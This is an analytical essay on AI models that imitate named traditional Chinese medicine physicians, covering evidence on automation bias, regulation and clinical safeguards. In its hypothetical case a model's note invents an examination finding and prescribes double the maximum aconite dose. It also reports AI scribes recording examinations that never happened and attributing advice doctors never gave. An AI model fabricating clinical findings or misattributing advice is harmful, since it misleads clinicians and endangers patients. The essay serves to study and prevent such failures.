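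A consistent model can agree with a physician more often than she agrees with herself, just as a model can agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. If Dr Shen doubles the poria for 80% of patients like Mrs Wu, with no pattern to the exceptions, a model that always doubles it will match her 80% of the time, but two of her own decisions will match each other only 68% of the time. Her agreement with herself is therefore a useful benchmark for the model's agreement with her, but not an upper limit on it. The model would still differ from her in never making an exception.

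### Do the weights belong to the judge?

Later work suggested that these formulas could do well without capturing anything distinctive about the individual psychologists. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports that he and a colleague replaced the psychologists' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each score's effect. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for formulas with the psychologists' weights and 0.34 for formulas with equal weights.

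Doctors who weigh signs differently often reach similar conclusions. Suppose Dr Shen and Dr Lin both judge how cold a patient's condition is from two signs, the pain and the tongue. Dr Shen gives the pain twice the weight of the tongue, and Dr Lin does the opposite. Even if the two signs vary equally and are uncorrelated, the doctors' judgements will have a correlation of 0.80. A model of Dr Lin would therefore look like a good model of Dr Shen until someone tested it on patients whose pain and tongue indicate very different degrees of cold. This is why the swap and the unusual cases are so important.

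Researchers also disagreed about how often formulas outperform experts. In 1976, Robert Libby reported that 77% of 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than formulas based on their own judgements. Goldberg rescaled the financial figures, some of which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the formulas then predicted better than the officers.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this kind. On average, the formulas' correlation with the correct answer was 0.07 higher than the judges'. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and in medicine it was zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a smaller set of studies raised the estimate for medicine to 0.35. Because the results depend so much on the method, there is little basis for assuming that a model of an experienced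 physician will be more accurate than the physician.

### Skill, habit or error

Even if Dr Shen's model passes every control and reliably predicts when she will double the poria, she may not be right to double it. She may have noticed that patients with a certain kind of tongue need more. Her teacher may have always prescribed 30 g, or the clinic's pharmacy may pack poria in large bags. She may also have misremembered the recommended dose. The model would get the same similarity score in each case.

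Training on a physician's past decisions will tend to remove her occasional slips but preserve her consistent mistakes. If Dr Shen occasionally writes 50 g when she means 15 g, the model will see the correct dose far more often and will probably learn that. If she believes 50 g is correct, the model will learn to prescribe it every time. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that a formula built from several judges will also inherit any misconceptions they share. A model of one physician is at greater risk of inheriting misconceptions because it has no colleagues' decisions to offset her errors.

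A physician who raises the dose when particular signs are present may be following a rule, whereas giving every patient the same dose suggests habit. If her colleagues at the same clinic prescribe the same way, the cause may be the pharmacy or a local custom. Consistent prescribing doesn't show that a rule is correct, because a physician can also apply a mistaken rule consistently.

Showing Dr Shen the pattern in her own decisions also helps. Doherty and colleagues describe this as a major use of models of judgement. People who see the weights behind their own decisions learn complex tasks much better than people who only hear whether they were right. If Dr Shen learned that she doubles the poria mainly for patients over 60, she might explain why, or be surprised and reconsider. Other doctors could then judge her explanation without knowing whose it was. However, they might reject a good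 idea because it is unfamiliar or accept an error they share.

Finding out whether the larger dose helps patients would still take a randomised trial. Goldberg could check his psychologists' ratings against independently made diagnoses, but there is no comparable check on Mrs Wu's syndrome.

A physician's skill may also lie in a part of the work that the model never does. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. The doctors could identify the features that mattered but combined them poorly. If the same is true of Dr Shen, her expertise lies mainly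 in observations such as feeling that Mrs Wu's pulse is tight, which she makes before the model receives the record. A model trained to copy her prescriptions would then be learning the weaker part of her work.

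## Risks and safeguards when such models are used in clinics

Suppose a community clinic installs the model trained on Dr Shen's prescriptions because its average safety score is high. The clinic can't tell from the average that a few of the model's doses were dangerous. A young doctor there sees Mrs Wu, whose cold pain has returned, and asks the model for a plan. The model writes a four-line note that looks exactly like one of Dr Shen's. It records a tight pulse, although the doctor never felt her pulse, and prescribes 30 g of *fuzi* (processed aconite root), twice the maximum in the pharmacopoeia. It also leaves out the instruction to boil the root first. The doctor signs the note because he has twenty patients waiting and has read hundreds like it.

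The evaluators could have prevented this by counting dangerous prescriptions separately, and a pharmacist may still refuse to dispense the herbs. But many clinics rely mainly on the doctor who reads the draft, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the doctor's review is a weak safeguard on its own.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own.

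Training doctors to use AI does not remove the risk that they will rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

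Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the errors lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, participants' accuracy with wrong advice was well below what they achieved alone.

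Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the images correctly, compared with 45.5% for very experienced readers. Both groups got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a similar pattern among radiology residents. Wrong risk estimates lowered the share of correct management decisions from 84.0% to 67.3%, and diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in their training but not among advanced residents.

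Promoters of language models of famous physicians want the models to help less experienced doctors. These doctors have the most to gain from good advice, but they are also the least able to recognise when advice is bad.

### Errors in drafts

Correcting a draft differs from choosing a diagnosis because the doctor may not be looking for a mistake. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. According to epocrates, the physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

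Doctors who edit a model's draft may still keep much of its content. Mass General Brigham describes an earlier study of GPT-4 in which replies that physicians had edited were closer in length and content to the model's drafts than to replies that physicians wrote themselves. The physicians judged that 7.1% of the unedited drafts could put the patient at risk, usually because the draft didn't tell the patient to seek care urgently. Doctors can easily miss this omission when a reply is fluent.

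Clinicians seem more sceptical of model-drafted replies in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. This is somewhat reassuring, but a clinician can shorten a reply and correct its tone without noticing a wrong dose.

Records have the same weakness. *Beyond human ears* reports that ambient scribes have recorded examinations that never took place in clinical notes, so Mrs Wu's invented pulse is a realistic example. Studies of scribes have mostly measured time saved and doctors' workload. *From authoring to editing* points out that these results do not show whether doctors catch errors when they review the notes, or whether they review them at all.

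### Why assistance helped in some studies

Other experiments found that doctors did better with a model's help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, and could change their answers after reading the answers and sources given by a system called CORA. CORA used the open model Llama-4 Scout, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cited what it found.

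The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA's answer was correct for 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time, though they would also have copied all its mistakes.

CORA's citations helped physicians when its answer was right but did harm when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because CORA's answer may have persuaded some physicians first and led them to read the sources generously.

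These figures help to explain why the results of such studies vary so much. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their own in 35.4% of cases where only they were right. The effect of assistance is then roughly:

gain = 0.643 × (share of cases where only the model is right)

loss = 0.354 × (share of cases where only the doctor is right)

In Chanda's study, the gain was 14.9 percentage points and the loss 2.3. Six further physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA shared, which brings the net gain down to the reported 11.8 points. Suppose instead that the model was wrong half the time, as ChatGPT-4o's altered advice was in the Pakistani trial, and that its mistakes were unrelated to the physicians' own. If the physicians switched answers at the same rates as before, the gain would be 9.4 points (0.643 × 0.292 × 0.5) and the loss 12.5 points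 (0.354 × 0.708 × 0.5), leaving them about three points worse off. The loss exceeds the gain once the model is wrong more than about 43% of the time, though physicians would presumably trust such a model less as they learned how often it was wrong.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. The physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with an assistant based on GPT-4o and 62.3% without it, but consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Without the assistant, the physicians could not look anything up, which made it seem more useful than it would in an ordinary clinic. One of the paper's three affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

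This study measured overreliance more carefully than most because it also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the physicians could not see it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who did not see it. Only the 17-percentage-point difference could be due to the assistant, and with so few cases even that may be chance.

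Doctors who could use their normal resources gained less in an earlier trial with GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the unassisted group. *AI Consilium* notes that a later trial on managing patients did find an improvement, but the assisted doctors took longer. It also cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which assisted clinicians did better on average for several diagnostic tasks. The effects varied by model and type of case, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results went unpublished.

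Less evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had this help from notes by doctors who did not. The paper describes this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the model's content. That seems too strong, because a doctor can accept a wrong suggestion and write it up in the usual way.

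### Risks that come from imitation

Imitation makes some of these problems worse. A reviewer who knows Dr Shen's work may let an odd dose pass because it looks like one of her habits. If the dose is one of her consistent mistakes, the model will repeat it in every hospital that installs the model. Zhejiang's TCM data network connects 256 institutions, and a model distributed through a network that size could spread an error that once affected one clinic. The dose would then recur throughout those institutions' records, and a later model trained on them would learn it as common practice.

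A model may also apply a physician's habits to patients whom that physician would have treated differently or referred to someone else. Kaiwen Hu's model was tested only on people with lung nodules, and its prescriptions for all of them drew heavily on his usual herbs. Nobody knows what it would prescribe for Mrs Wu, but it might well include many of the same herbs.

Training records also don't reflect later changes in a physician's practice. Qin Bowei, one of the five physicians behind Med-Shicheng, died in 1970. In 2003, China withdrew approval for *guan mutong*, a vine that doctors had long prescribed, because it contains aristolochic acid, which can destroy the kidneys and cause cancer. A living physician would have stopped using it, but a model of someone who died earlier can avoid it only if the developers remove it from the training records or block it afterwards.

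Finally, a model can attribute advice to a physician who never gave it, as already happens with AI scribes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft note with the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had told a cardiologist about previous cancer treatment. The cardiologist's team noticed the error. If they had missed it, the next reader would have seen a cardiologist's recommendation to continue chemotherapy in a note that looked normal.

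### AI versions of named doctors

In China, such models have moved beyond research. At a congress in Hangzhou in June 2026, a senior provincial official included "digital twin robots" of renowned veteran TCM doctors among 22 digital services that Zhejiang had built, according to *The 1st World Congress of Artificial Intelligence in TCM Held in Hangzhou* (2026), published by the event's host, the World Federation of Chinese Medicine Societies (WFCMS). The WFCMS call for papers had listed the use of AI to collect and apply renowned practitioners' experience as its first topic. Xinhua reported in October that digital twin robots and remote consultations were bringing care to underserved communities.

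Neither WFCMS's account of the congress nor Xinhua's report explains how the robots work, what the doctors agreed to, or who is responsible for a mistake. So it is hard to tell whether a robot prescribes as a particular doctor would or only presents general advice with that doctor's face and voice, and the two may look the same to a patient.

Consent is simplest when the physician takes part in the project, as Hu and Gu Xiaohong did. The dead physicians Med-Shicheng draws on could not have agreed to it. China's Civil Code protects a person's name, likeness and voice, and allows close relatives to act when someone misuses a dead person's name or likeness. A family that permits use of the name still can't judge whether a prescription is what the physician would have wanted.

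Even a living physician who consents to a model being trained on her records has not approved each prescription it later generates. An agreement with Dr Shen should therefore specify which diseases the model may be used for, who approves new versions, and how she can withdraw her name. Patients should know that she has not seen their case. With a label such as "based on Dr Shen's records up to 2025, checked by the doctor who signs below", Mrs Wu would know whom to ask about her herbs.

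### Law and official guidance

Chinese rules place responsibility on the doctor in the consultation. The health authorities' 2022 trial rules for online care require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace a doctor. *AI healthcare revolution from China draws global attention* (2025), on Hangzhou's English-language government website, presents a local start-up's systems as capable of diagnosing patients and prescribing herbal remedies. Under the 2022 rules, such a system could only suggest a prescription in an online consultation.

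Government policy has since encouraged wider use. *AI与伦理* (张, 2026), an article on AI and medical ethics, notes that the State Council called in August 2025 for AI to assist diagnosis and treatment, and that five government departments issued guidance for the health sector in November. In the same article, the medical historian Zhang Daqing argues that doctors' trust in AI depends partly on whether it is clear who is liable when an AI-assisted diagnosis goes wrong. In August 2026, the science ministry named unclear accountability as a risk in ethical guidelines that cover AI medical imaging.

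The most detailed Chinese recommendations come from experts and have no legal force. China Science Daily reported in August 2026 that a panel of 39 specialists in medicine, law, ethics, AI and health management had agreed on 28 recommendations after two Delphi rounds. The panel treats generative AI as an aid without authority to diagnose or decide. It recommends that a doctor give final approval and that hospitals test a system locally before using it, record how each decision was made, and be able to stop the system in an emergency. It also wants outside audits, incident reports, compensation for harm and a right for patients to refuse AI. The panel's organisers acknowledge that expert agreement is not evidence that these measures make patients safer.

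Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration. Among other conditions, it must let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Chanda's results suggest that showing sources may not be enough for independent review, since physicians gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

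Utah has gone further with a trial it announced in January 2026. A system from the company Doctronic may renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors have checked an initial batch of renewals in each class of drug. A renewal repeats a decision a doctor has already made, but TCM follow-up usually involves changing the formula. Mrs Wu's second prescription kept only one herb from her first, so success in Utah would not show that a model could safely manage her treatment.

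International guidance on AI in traditional medicine is much more general. WFCMS describes the Hangzhou Declaration, released at the June congress, as a statement of principles, priorities and plans for cooperation. The declaration calls for data security, technical standards, open sharing and ethical norms. 新华网's *当千年岐黄遇见AI，全球专家学者在杭城共探“中医药+人工智能”新范式* (2026) adds that its backers want a permanent international network and an open research platform. Zhang Boli, a vice-president of WFCMS, told the congress that generative AI could bring security problems and a loss of control, and that the field needed management measures. Shared standards would help evaluators compare systems, but these aims are too general for a hospital to use in deciding when to switch a system off.

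The World Health Organization (WHO) has also concentrated on the wider framework. Its July 2025 technical brief with two other UN agencies, *Mapping the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Traditional Medicine*, deals largely with data quality, national policy and the protection of traditional knowledge from misuse. WHO's *From policy to practice*, a document for a session at its traditional medicine summit, aimed to discuss how responsible AI could improve quality, safety and access. Neither document is a protocol for testing a prescribing model, so hospitals have to work out how to do this themselves.

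### Which safeguard catches which failure

No single safeguard would have caught everything that went wrong with Mrs Wu's prescription.

| Failure | Safeguard | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive dose, forbidden pair, missing boiling instruction | A program that blocks the prescription | Permitted herbs that do not suit the patient |
| Invented finding | The doctor records the findings before seeing the draft | A finding that the doctor got wrong |
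| The physician's own mistakes | A reviewer from outside the physician's school | Mistakes that the whole profession shares |
| Habits applied to the wrong patients | A stated scope, enforced by the software | Unusual patients within the scope |
| Accepted treatments that do not work | Comparison of patients' outcomes | Rare harms |
| New or rare errors | Monitoring after release | Harm that nobody connects with the model |

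The automatic check should come first because fatigue doesn't affect it. Suppose a model makes ten serious errors in 1,000 prescriptions, six of them in doses or forbidden pairs. If doctors catch a third of errors, as physicians in Biro's study did with messages, about seven errors will reach patients. If a program stops those six, doctors would then miss about three of the remaining four. The benefit will be smaller if doctors read less carefully because they know the program is there. Some doctors exceed the official range deliberately, so the program could require a second signature for those doses instead of refusing them.

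Software can also control the order of work. If the young doctor had to enter Mrs Wu's pulse before the draft appeared, the model could not supply it for him. He could also record his own syndrome diagnosis before seeing the draft, so that any disagreement would be obvious. Recording a diagnosis first does not guarantee that a doctor will keep a correct one. Chanda's physicians answered first and still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. A clinic can measure how well its doctors check drafts by occasionally inserting a faulty one and intercepting it before it reaches a patient.

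An outside reviewer should judge whether a prescription is safe and reasonable, while Dr Shen's disciples judge whether it resembles what she would have prescribed. A follower of Liu Wansu may dislike her warming tonics on principle, so the reviewer should have to justify stopping a prescription with a reason that a doctor of any school could assess, such as an aconite dose at twice the limit, rather than a preference for cooling treatments.

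Developers can start by restricting a model to the kinds of patients it was tested on. Hu's model would then produce results only for adults with lung nodules, which would exclude Mrs Wu. A warning in the manual would be less effective because a busy doctor can ignore it.

Every reviewer will miss some mistakes because the whole profession makes them, and only patients' outcomes can reveal these. A health authority could randomly assign some clinics to use the model and others to continue as before, then compare patients' pain after three months. If the results were the same, the model might still save time, but if patients did worse, its high similarity to Dr Shen would not justify using it. Such a trial would probably be too small to detect a rare poisoning.

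Testing before release is becoming more organised. In September 2026, Zhejiang's health and drug authorities opened their first 14 centres for the clinical validation of medical AI, according to Hangzhou Net. But a system can change with every update, and doctors may use it in ways testers did not expect, so someone has to keep checking it after release.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* offers a practical model for checking AI-written notes. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for invented content, omissions, material that did not belong in the note, and bias, and rated the possible harm of each error from 0 to 5. A sample of 356 notes would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 notes.

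Clinics therefore need to investigate reported harm as well as check samples. Each patient's file should record which version of the model produced a draft and what the doctor changed. If Mrs Wu develops an irregular heartbeat after taking her decoction, the clinic can then find every other patient who received *fuzi* based on a draft from the same version and call them that day.
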